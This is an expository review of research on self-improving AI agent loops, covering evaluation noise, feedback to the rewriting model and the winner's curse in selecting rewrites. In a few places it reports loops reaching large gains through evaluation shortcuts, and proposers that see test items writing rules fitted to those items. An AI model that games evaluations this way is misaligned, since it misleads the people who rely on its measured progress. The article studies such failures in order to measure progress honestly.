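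Repeated runs of real agents show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, while the simple formula predicts 2.1. The agent could be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks in all of five attempts and 47% in none of them, so the variation between runs came mostly from the remaining 37% or so.

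Even 500 tasks leave a lot of noise. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula for *N* gives 9 full evaluations of each agent to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next token every time, did not make the results repeatable, and it cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

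Zeng and colleagues also measured σ by repeating a fixed set of test tasks, so their figure of 23 runs already includes the benefit of shared tasks. It does not show whether the better method would also perform better on different tasks.

### Helpful candidates and unreliable selectors

The resolution hypothesis is about proposers as well as scores. To test it, Zeng and colleagues had a model study attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks and write 100 skills, each a short set of instructions for the agent. The agent then attempted ten other tasks 16 times with each skill. The average success rate was 49.2%, and the best skill reached 57.5%.

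That lead is weak evidence of a real difference by itself. With 160 attempts per skill, the standard error of each skill's score could be as high as 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good skills would lead the average by about 2.5 standard errors through luck alone.

A comparison with simulated pools is more convincing. Picking the best skill separately for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, while the same procedure applied to simulated pools of equally good skills gave 58.4%. The 3.4-point difference is evidence that some skills really were better, but its size depends on a statistical setting that limits how alike the skills can be. Other settings gave differences from 2.2 points, where the margins of error overlapped, to 6.4 points. Some skills probably do help, but their advantage is modest, and getting all of it requires choosing a skill separately for each task.

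Selectors could not find them. The coin-flip result of 49.7% came from a selector that used one attempt per candidate, on a second pool of 100 skills scored on 11 tasks. The selection rules of two published methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, used two attempts and scored 48.6%. Model judges that read the full record of an attempt scored between 45.4% and 49.0%.

The comparisons appear to have been made task by task, so the selector had only one pass or fail as evidence about each skill, and ties were broken at random. A real loop has more evidence because it adds up results over a set of tasks. The finding that selection is no better than a coin flip therefore shouldn't be applied to loops with larger evaluations.

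A re-evaluation of real runs is closer to practice and supports the hypothesis better. Zeng and colleagues took eight runs of GEPA and eight of SkillOpt-Lite with each of two models. These loops had scored each version with one pass over 18 validation tasks, and those scores had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran every version eight times on the same 18 tasks, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. Overfitting to the tasks can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same, so the recorded gains were almost entirely due to luck in the scoring.

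The improvements are also about as large as luck would produce. Noise of 3.8 points on the 53 test tasks corresponds to roughly 6.5 points on 18 tasks. If a loop scores four equally good versions with that much noise, the highest score will be 6.7 points above the first on average.

The errors also made independent runs diverge. All runs began with the same agent, but by the last round the standard deviation of their true quality was about 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model.

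If noise is the bottleneck, reducing it should help even when the proposer stays the same. Zeng and colleagues tested this with SkillOpt-Lite by averaging 16 validation passes instead of using one. Over 16 runs, the mean final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single passes, an ordinary version sometimes scored as high as 80% by luck, and the loop then stalled because no later version could beat that score, a case of the winner's curse. The experiment is the most direct evidence that noise is the bottleneck, since only the evaluation changed. Still, a mean gain of 3 points is small for 16 times as much validation.

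Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the model's weights frozen in all their experiments, ran the candidate-level tests only on Terminal-Bench, and did not test program evolution. Stronger models might also be less noisy, but among the six models tested, noise fell mainly where success rates were close to 100% and there was little room for improvement.

### Loops that produced lasting gains

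Some loops have produced improvements far too large to be noise. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved a browser-using agent on 300 synthetic tasks and tested it on 1,260 unseen tasks from WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of ten web applications. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0% with the model unchanged, even when every attempt that an audit had flagged as invalid was counted as a failure. The standard error of that difference is less than 2 percentage points.

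Much of this gain comes from the weakness of the starting agent, which was built for coding and had only just acquired a browser. On one application for managing prescriptions, it solved 20% of the tasks before evolution and 95% after. An existing browser agent with the same model solved 86.1% of the benchmark. The evolved agent beat this stronger baseline by 6.9 points, which is still a clear improvement because a benchmark of 1,260 tasks can detect differences of about 3 points.

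The same system's result on TerminalWorld, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is much less certain. The score inside the loop rose from 50.5% to 100%, while the number of held-out tasks solved rose from 25 to 28 out of 41. The three extra tasks are a gain of 7.3 percentage points, about the standard error of a single score on a test this small, so attempting each of the 41 tasks once can't establish whether the gain is real.

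Zeng and colleagues' experiments also produced a large, real gain. On ALFWorld, two methods that can rewrite the agent's code raised the agent's score by 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent remembered only its last two steps, and changing that setting alone added 29 points in one run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement on Polyglot also persisted on a larger test, but was smaller. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225 tasks. If the results on the 50 selection tasks were the same in both tests, the agent went from solving about 25 of the other 175 tasks to about 50.

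These successes are compatible with the resolution hypothesis because the effects were large. If a starting agent has one serious fault, fixing it helps on most tasks, and even a noisy evaluation will detect the improvement. Once the loop has fixed such faults, the remaining improvements may be worth only 2 or 3 points each, which the same evaluation cannot reliably detect. A loop can therefore improve quickly at first and then stall, even though its proposer is as good as before. However, a large gain does not prove that the agent is better, since many of the largest gains that Zeng and colleagues audited came from evaluation shortcuts.

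### Spending a limited budget on better resolution

The simplest way to detect smaller improvements is to run more tests, either on new tasks or by repeating the old ones. In the earlier example of two agents that solve 40% and 45% of tasks, making four attempts at each of the 60 tasks reduces the standard error of the paired difference from 4.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Attempting 240 different tasks once each takes the same number of attempts and reduces the standard error to 2.3 points.

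Repeating tasks works almost as well as adding new ones here because a small rewrite changes the chance of success by similar amounts on different tasks, while the outcome of each attempt is highly random. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from generating different answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers therefore adds a lot of statistical power.

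Repeated runs only make the result more precise for the tasks already in the evaluation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran coding agents many times on a single task. Telling the agents apart on that task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and detecting a planned model upgrade would take about 21. Neither result would show how the agents perform on other tasks. When good new tasks are available at the same price as repeats, they are the better choice.

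Either option becomes expensive when a loop produces many agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. At that rate, testing all 80 new agents on 200 tasks each would have cost about $93,000, more than four times the cost of the entire run. Staged evaluation avoids most of that expense by dropping weak agents early.

The gates reduce testing, but they also reject some good agents and pass some weak ones. By the simple formula, an agent that truly solves 45% of tasks would miss the 40% threshold on 60 tasks about a quarter of the time. On Polyglot, the gate came after only 10 tasks, where an agent that solves half of all tasks would fail 38% of the time and one that solves 30% would pass 15% of the time. An agent's 200-task score also includes the 60 results that got it through the gate, so any luck that helped it pass also raises its final score.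 DarwinX reduces this problem by retesting promising versions, with three attempts per task for screening and five for confirmation.

Another approach is to measure something less noisy than success. Zeng and colleagues looked at the commands an agent runs to check its own work, such as a test after an edit, and recorded how often the output would let the agent see that something had failed. The variance of this measure between repeated evaluations was 13 to 57 times lower than that of pass or fail, which makes its standard deviation about 4 to 8 times lower.

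A measure is more informative the more it changes when the agent improves, relative to how much it varies by chance. A score that is the same for every agent has no noise, but it can't detect an improvement. The published ratios cover only the chance variation.

Such measures can at least show that a rewrite changed the agent's behaviour. With one method, the share of file edits followed directly by a check fell by 18 percentage points, a clear change despite the noise, but the success rate showed no detectable change. Running fewer checks may have lowered the success rate by too little to detect, or not at all. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend these measures for diagnosis and warn that an agent passing more intermediate checks need not solve more tasks. A selector that rewarded these measures directly could end up with an agent that runs many pointless tests.

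### Choosing tasks to suit the rewrite

Most loops test every rewrite on the same tasks, including many that the rewrite can't affect. If a change to date handling matters on 3 tasks out of 30, the other 27 add noise and almost no information about its benefit. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessLens, a system that chooses the test tasks separately for each rewrite.

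HarnessLens first runs the original agent twice on 30 training tasks. Models group the tasks by goal, read the records of the attempts, and propose changes, each tied to a specific behaviour and to the attempts that revealed it. The system applies one change to a copy of the agent and picks at least five tasks to test the change. These include a task that the original agent failed and that requires the new behaviour, as well as tasks where the change might make the agent perform worse.

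The current and changed agents each attempt these tasks twice under matched conditions. A model compares the two sets of records without seeing what was changed, and other models then judge whether the change explains the differences. The change advances if they attribute at least one improvement to it and no harm. The success rate must then also rise on a second batch, made up mostly of tasks not used in the first test.

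In effect, HarnessLens looks for a large effect on a few relevant tasks instead of a small effect on the average. It requires tracing the cause of a gain because scores on a batch of five or six tasks are extremely noisy. In four recorded runs with 19 completed comparisons, a rule that accepted every rewrite that raised the score on its first batch would have accepted 10, while HarnessLens accepted 5. One rejected rewrite scored 50 points higher than the current agent, but the records showed no recovered task that the change could explain.

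Xu and colleagues tested HarnessLens with three coding agents on four benchmarks and reported average relative gains of 7.6% to 13.6% on held-out tasks, or 3.1 to 5.7 percentage points. The system used at most 200 task attempts and model sessions combined, while the three competing methods could use between 300 and 4,800 task attempts. HarnessLens never did worse than the original agent on the held-out tasks.

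The HarnessLens comparison is too small to show how much each part of the method contributes. On 72 difficult database questions, the full system raised the success rate from 37.5% to 45.8%. The rate stayed at 37.5% when the system used fixed or random batches, and also when it accepted rewrites on the score alone. But the full gain was 6 tasks, from one run and one attempt per task, and its standard error is about 8 points by the simple formula.

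HarnessLens was also one of the seven methods that Zeng and colleagues ran repeatedly. On ALFWorld, SpreadsheetBench and OfficeQA, it returned the original agent unchanged in 47 of 71 runs, and its average effect ranged from −1.1 to +3.2 points across the three benchmarks and three models. It missed the large gain on ALFWorld that the two code-rewriting methods found, perhaps because it edits only instructions, skills and tool descriptions. So the evidence that HarnessLens avoids bad rewrites is stronger than the evidence that it finds good ones. Xu and colleagues describe its verification as a filter, which can only keep improvements that the proposer can write.

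## What feedback the rewriting agent receives

In a loop, the selector uses evaluation results to choose between versions, and the proposer uses them to work out what to change. A pass rate can work well for the selector if the evaluation is large enough, but it gives the proposer very little information. A score on 60 tasks has only 61 possible values, which is less than six bits. A drop from 30 solved tasks to 27 could mean that the agent ran out of time, edited the wrong file or never tested its work. The commands, outputs and error messages recorded during the 60 attempts could show which of these happened.

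More tests help the selector choose among the rewrites it has. Better feedback can improve the rewrites themselves.

### Reflecting on failures

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), one of the methods that Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated, improves the prompts of a system that may call a language model several times. It splits its training tasks into a feedback set, which the proposer learns from, and a selection set, which is used only for scoring.

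In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few tasks from the feedback set. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt, along with text such as a compiler's error message or a list of requirements the answer failed to meet. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the text, looks for the instructions responsible for the failures, and writes a new prompt. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If the score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to its pool and scores it on the selection set.

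Most evaluators already produce this kind of text and then discard it. A program that doesn't compile and one that returns a wrong answer both score zero, though they need different repairs.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on six benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.9%, using about 3,900 attempts per benchmark. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% with 24,000 attempts, although it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. GEPA used most of its attempts to score prompts for selection. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts on the feedback set to reach its best prompts, so finding out what to change took far fewer attempts than checking whether the change helped.

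GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise still mattered. It favours prompts that score highest on many individual tasks, even if their average score isn't the best. On four of the benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average.

Results are less impressive on longer agent tasks, where reading about failures evidently doesn't guarantee a useful repair. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to two harnesses on a banking benchmark and on Terminal-Bench 2, then ran the original and final agents eight times on every task. The success rate changed by +0.8 and −0.8 points on banking and by +2.7 and −1.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.

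The repair also has to be specific. The same researchers took 16 individual changes from agents evolved by several methods and added each one to the original agent. Fifteen of them worked better than a generic reminder to check tools and verify results. With one harness, the reminder lowered the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.9% to 65.7%.

### Giving the proposer the full record

GEPA's proposer receives a handful of attempts by one version. A fault in a harness can take longer to show up, for example when a memory rule discards a detail that the agent needs many steps later. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier version as ordinary files. A trace records the prompts, tool calls and outputs of an attempt.

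The proposer is Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, which searches the files with standard commands. It can't read them all, since one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier methods gave proposers between 100 and 30,000 tokens per step. In the most demanding setting, the Meta-Harness proposer opened a median of 82 files per round.

Lee and colleagues tested which information mattered by restricting what the proposer could read. The task was text classification, such as predicting a criminal charge from a case description. The harness selected labelled examples to store and show to the model. The table gives the accuracy of the harnesses that each version of the proposer wrote.

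| What the proposer could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Harnesses that beat a prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median harness written with full traces beat the best harness written without them. Summaries made almost no difference, probably because a model summarises an attempt before it is clear which details will matter.

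These accuracies come from the tasks used during the search, and they are not independent because the harnesses within a search build on one another. Still, a 15-point difference in the median is large. The harness that the full system finally selected also outperformed the best hand-designed alternative on held-out examples, with 48.6% accuracy against 40.9%.

A full record also lets the proposer compare versions. In the search on Terminal-Bench 2, two early candidates combined different code fixes with changes to the prompt, and both did worse than the version they started from. Because both included the same prompt change, the proposer tested the code fixes without it. With only the scores, it could easily have abandoned the code fixes too.

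### Comparing attempts across tasks and agents

*Mendel Gödel Machine* makes comparison a regular part of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the clade-based system, normally base each rewrite on one agent's failure at one task. The new system keeps that kind of rewrite and adds two more:

- **Reaction-norm mutation** gives the proposer the same agent's attempts at two tasks, preferably both failures, so that it can look for a common cause. In biology, a reaction norm is the way one genotype performs across different environments.
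- **Cross-lineage hybridization** gives the proposer attempts at the same task by agents from two branches of the archive. If one agent succeeded, the proposer looks for the behaviour that made the difference and writes its own version of it into the other agent. It does not copy code across.

Both use attempts already in the archive, so they need no extra task runs. The system also favours tasks that at least one agent has failed, so two agents are more likely to have attempted the same task.

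A simple model shows why comparison might help. An agent has *L* parts, of which *d* are faulty. Each task depends on *k* of the parts, and the agent solves it only if all *k* work. If the parts are drawn independently, the chance of solving a task is

P(success) = ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*.

An agent with 4 faulty parts out of 40 would solve about 53% of tasks that depend on six parts each. The proposer can't see which parts are faulty. It draws up a set of suspects *C*, picks one, and repairs it with probability *s* if it really is faulty. The chance that the rewrite fixes something is then

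*p* = *s* × (the share of parts in *C* that are faulty).

After a single failure, any of the six parts could be at fault. If only one is faulty, *p* = *s*/6. If a second task fails because of the same part, and the two tasks have only two parts in common, the faulty part must be one of those two, and *p* rises to *s*/2. A successful attempt by another agent can similarly rule out parts.

The paper proves that both comparisons raise *p*, provided the comparative evidence is sound. Much of the argument depends on that condition. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, the parts they share might all be working, and the proposer would then change something that didn't need fixing. The size of the advantage in the paper's simulations was chosen by hand, and when it was zero, the new system did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether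 a real proposer benefits.

Both systems started from the same agent, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and were limited to 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites. The last two rows show how the agents that were evolved on Polyglot performed on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
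| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks. The lead of about nine tasks on Polyglot is more convincing, especially since the agent also did better on two benchmarks not used in its evolution.

The ablation is harder to interpret. On Polyglot, the system reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. Neither component alone clearly beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, but together they reached 93.2%. They may complement each other, or the full system may have had a lucky run. The paper reports few independent runs, so the 15-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is promising but its size is uncertain.

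### Feedback over several rounds

In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) examined how much the new attempts from each round help the proposer over time. They evolved written skills for an agent in 14 combinations of model and benchmark. In each combination, the proposer saw only failed attempts in one run, only successful attempts in another, and both in a third. Each run lasted up to ten rounds of about 40 training attempts each.

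Failures were more useful feedback than successes. The skill's validation score improved in 11 of the 14 combinations when the proposer received only failures, in 10 when it received both, and in 6 when it received only successes. Liu and colleagues then chose the skill with the best validation score in each combination. They chose an evolved skill 11 times, and none of those skills came from a run with only successes.

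On spreadsheet tasks, for example, failed attempts showed that the agent wrote formulas that left the required cells empty. The proposer added a rule to write the values, reopen the file and check the cells. With GPT-5.5, the success rate on test tasks rose from 50.2% to 85.8%. When the proposer received only successful attempts, the rate ended at 47.7%, because those attempts did not reveal the fault.

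Examples of successful attempts can also mislead the rewriting agent. On a mathematics benchmark, a proposer using DeepSeek V4-Pro saw eight successful attempts and inferred a rule to answer with the full text of an option instead of its label. The validation score fell from 40.0% to 11.4%, and the loop rejected the change.

Only 55 of 388 candidates set a new best validation score. The rate fell from 23% in the first four rounds (38 of 167) to 8% after that (17 of 221). This drop is poor evidence that later feedback is less useful, because records become rarer even when scores differ only by luck. If all candidates were as good as the original skill, the *n*th would set a record with probability 1/(*n* + 1), assuming no ties. That averages 32% over the first four rounds and 12% over the next six.

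Six of the 11 winning skills first appeared in rounds 6 to 9, so a four-round limit would have missed them. Nine of the 11 improved the score on test tasks, by 0.5 to 37.7 points. One of the other two, a mathematics skill for GPT-5.5, gained 5.7 points in validation but lost 6.6 on the test.

### Rewriting an agent without task results

Unlike the methods described so far, ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, doesn't learn from attempts at tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, nearly matching the Darwin Gödel Machine (86.7%) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (88.3%). Each of the three final scores is an average of three runs on 60 tasks.

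ELITE's proposer works from the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes. In each round, it lists seven limitations it finds in the code, proposes a remedy for each, and implements each remedy in a separate copy of the agent. Automatic checks discard copies that don't compile or that break a required interface. A model then reads the remaining copies and judges which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another. It combines a compatible selection of them into a single new version, which must pass stricter checks, including a short trial of the agent's tool calls and main program.

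In one round, one copy reported whether a command had failed but timed out on very long outputs. Another could read long outputs but didn't report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code. Reading the two programs was enough to see that their changes should be combined.

ELITE relies on its automatic checks. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than the starting agent's. So the loop still needs to test that each new version works, even if it never measures how well the version solves tasks.

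Measurements the researchers made afterwards help explain why scoring candidates gave the other two systems so little advantage here. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Each of the six delivered most of the total gain, so a selector only had to avoid the seventh.

A variant of ELITE that chose one of the seven copies in each round, instead of combining them, gives a more direct estimate of how much task scores help. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro when it chose by scores on 30 of that benchmark's tasks, and 83.3% when a model chose by reading the code. Using task scores therefore raised the result by about eight points on SWE-bench Pro and two on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered it by two on Polyglot. Each variant had only one run, and there is no sign that scoring candidates produced a better agent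 in general.

ELITE did better on those other benchmarks, scoring 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 64.0% on both. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines stayed within about 1.5 points of the starting agent. One explanation is that the starting agent had faults that mattered mainly on SWE-bench Pro, and every method fixed them. Overfitting to SWE-bench Pro is less likely, because a version of ELITE that made only one rewrite per round, also without task results, showed the same pattern, with 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro and 64.0% on each of the others.

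Selection can still matter, especially when the proposer often writes bad changes. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, which used an older model, the variant that always built on the latest working version gained only 3 points, compared with 30 for the full system.

Task feedback also matters more when reading the code isn't enough to find what is wrong. In the Meta-Harness ablation, the proposer always had access to the code, but it needed traces to do well at text classification. A language model has a lot of knowledge about what makes a good coding agent, but probably less about which past cases help to classify a criminal charge.

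### Predicting the value of an edit

ELITE's integrator judges code by reading it. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tried to predict from the text of an edit how well the rewritten agent would score. Their system turns the edit into a list of 1,536 numbers with a standard text-embedding model, and then compresses the list to eight. A linear formula combines these with the parent's success rate:

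predicted score = *w* · (parent's success rate, eight numbers from the edit) + *b*.

Each run first makes 96 edits and tests each resulting agent four times on 16 tasks to fit the weights *w* and the constant *b*. During the search, the proposer writes eight edits at a time, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

With GPT-4o, the final agent solved 87.0% of held-out problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises. A version that used only the parent's success rate solved 84.2%, and one that used selection in the style of the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 85.1%. Over twelve runs, the 95% interval for the final agent's lead was 0.7 to 5.0 points over the parent-only version and −0.9 to 4.7 points over Huxley-Gödel selection, so the second comparison is inconclusive. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final agent and Huxley-Gödel selection were practically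 equal, at 86.6% and 86.5%.

The text of an edit therefore contains only a little information about its value. The rank correlation between predicted and measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Gathering the data to fit the formula also took most of the task attempts in each HumanEval+ run (7,296 of 8,496). Prediction would save more attempts if one fitted formula could be reused across many searches, but Darzi and colleagues fitted a new one for every run.

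### The risk of showing the proposer too much

The traces that help a proposer find a fault also contain the tasks, and sometimes the answers. A proposer that sees the evaluation items can write rules that work only on those items.

Meta-Harness ran this risk on Terminal-Bench 2, where it searched for a harness and measured the final result on the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argued that the benchmark was too small and expensive to split. They checked the evolved harnesses by hand and searched them for text copied from particular tasks. Such a search can find a copied file name but not a rule that sounds general and happens to help with one task. The final harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-designed harnesses it started from. That lead amounts to less than two tasks and is weak evidence that the harness would do better on new ones.

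Sometimes the goal is to fit the specific tasks used for feedback. Agrawal and colleagues used the same 35 KernelBench tasks for feedback and selection because they wanted fast programs for those tasks rather than a prompt that would work on future ones. The share of tasks with a program faster than the standard version rose from almost zero to over 20%.

When the agent must handle new tasks, the usual safeguard is to keep the proposer's examples separate from the tasks that decide the result. *HERO* (2026) did this when it reran Meta-Harness on four programming benchmarks. The proposer worked from 50 or 100 diagnostic examples and could not open the evaluation examples or reference answers. Even with this separation, the selector can favour versions that happen to suit the selection set, so GEPA's validation scores can overstate its gains. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill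 Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that GEPA and the similar method SkillOpt both assume that gains on their selection data carry over to unseen examples.

A stricter approach is to filter the traces. *Beneath the Surface* describes a loop in which a model reads only the agent's tool calls, their results and its final signal that it has finished. The loop withholds the task text, the rewards, the grader's output and the hidden tests. The model must separate what it observed from what it inferred, and the proposer works from the model's diagnosis. Only the selector uses the benchmark scores.

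This loop outperformed the one it was based on by 3.8 to 10.0 points in four settings, measured over all tasks, including those used in the search. The researchers also changed how the loop chose parents, wrote edits and accepted them, so the gain can't all be attributed to the filtered diagnosis. But the proposer evidently didn't need the test answers to write useful changes. The filter also removes the task text, which will make it hard for the diagnosing model to detect when an agent did careful work on the wrong problem.

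## Deciding which rewrites to keep

The selector has to decide which rewrites to keep, usually from a single noisy score for each. The most common rule is greedy acceptance, where the loop scores several candidates and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. A candidate can come first partly through luck, so the winning score is too high on average. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it gets worse as the noise or the number of candidates grows.

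### Why the best score is too high

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the size of the effect. Suppose the proposer writes *K* rewrites of the same incumbent. The true spread *s* is the standard deviation of their true quality, and the candidate noise *e* is the standard deviation of the error in each rewrite's own score. If both follow normal distributions, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), and the best of them lies above the candidates' average by

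measured lead = κ √(*s*² + *e*²)

on average. Here κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

Only part of this lead is real. True differences between the rewrites account for a share *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the variance in the measured scores. This share is the reliability ratio, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real:

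true lead = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) × measured lead.

With four candidates, *s* = 2 points and *e* = 5 points, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 1.03 × √29, or about 5.5 points. The reliability ratio is 4/29, or 0.14, so the winner's true lead is only about 0.8 points. The table shows how this changes with more candidates, or with 16 times as many test items, which cuts the noise to a quarter.

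| Candidates | Noise *e* | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 points | 5.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 16 | 5 points | 9.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.25 points | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |

Writing twelve more candidates adds 4 points to the measured lead but only half a point to the true one. The larger evaluation more than doubles the true lead, although the measured lead shrinks.

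These leads are over the average candidate, not the incumbent. If the average rewrite makes the agent 3 points worse, the best of four with *e* = 5 will on average score 2.5 points better than the incumbent but actually be 2.2 points worse. A greedy loop would often accept it and record progress. With *e* = 1.25, the best candidate would on average score 0.6 points worse than the incumbent, and the loop would reject it more often than not.

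The formula leaves out an error that all the candidates share. The loop compares them with the same incumbent on the same items, so if the incumbent scored low by chance, every candidate looks better than it is. This error averages zero on fresh items, but not on items the loop already used to choose the incumbent.

### Overstated gains in instruction-rewriting loops

To test the model, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school-level math word problems (GSM8K). In each round, the Qwen model was given four of its failures and wrote four new instructions. Hu and Tang held out 600 items per task for scoring.

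In some runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction improved it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Most of these later proposals were therefore harmful, and that is when a greedy loop most easily accepts a bad change. When the researchers picked winners using 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the measured lead was real.

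They then ran a larger study, with the design and hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs in each of four settings. The table shows results for the greedy loops after 20 rounds. The gap is the final score on the selection items minus held-out accuracy, and the gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction, both in points.

| Model and task | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 256 items |
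|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC but had no clear benefit on GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement. On Banking77, the score used in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

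The problem is easier to see when the starting instruction is already good, because the easy gains have already been made. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B began from a competent instruction, loops with 16 items recorded average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points, respectively.

GEPA, which revises prompts by reflecting on failures, has the same problem with the validation scores it uses for selection. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, those scores implied gains of 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the held-out gains were 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 items, the implied and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points. However, larger validation sets did not increase the held-out gains. Scoring each prompt on more items left less of the budget for writing prompts, so GEPA reflected on failures only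 3 to 5 times with 256 items, compared with about 40 times with 16.

MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, chooses from a fixed list of proposed instructions, so a small validation set doesn't let it try more proposals. On TREC, it gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five runs. On Banking77, the instructions it chose with 16 items were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores implied a gain of 5 points. A small validation set therefore overstates progress in both optimisers, but whether it also leads to a worse result depends partly on how the loop uses the evaluations that the smaller set frees up.

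All these experiments rewrote instructions, not agent code. The tasks were short questions with a fixed scoring rule, and the model usually gave the same answer each time. An agent that takes many random steps adds more noise to every score, which would make the winner's curse larger if the rewrites' true effects were similar.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on the Polyglot benchmark are an example with agent code. Its score rose by 24.0 points on the 50 selection tasks, which Zhang and colleagues drew at random from the benchmark, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark, so the selection tasks overstated the gain by 7.5 points. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the overstatement relative to tasks the loop had never used is probably closer to 10 points. The winner's curse predicts a difference in this direction, but chance alone moves a 50-task score by about 7 points, so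 one run can't establish the usual size of the effect in agent code.

### Rules for accepting a rewrite

If greedy acceptance lets in lucky rewrites, a stricter rule can require stronger evidence. Most stricter rules compare the candidate and the incumbent task by task, counting a win when only the candidate solves a task and a loss when only the incumbent does. Tasks that both solve or both fail give no information about which is better.

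Suppose a candidate has five wins, one loss and ten ties against the incumbent on 16 tasks. It scores 25 points higher, so greedy acceptance keeps it. But a fair coin would land heads at least five times in six tosses 11% of the time, so a significance test at the usual 5% level rejects the candidate. A candidate with no losses would need at least five wins to pass.

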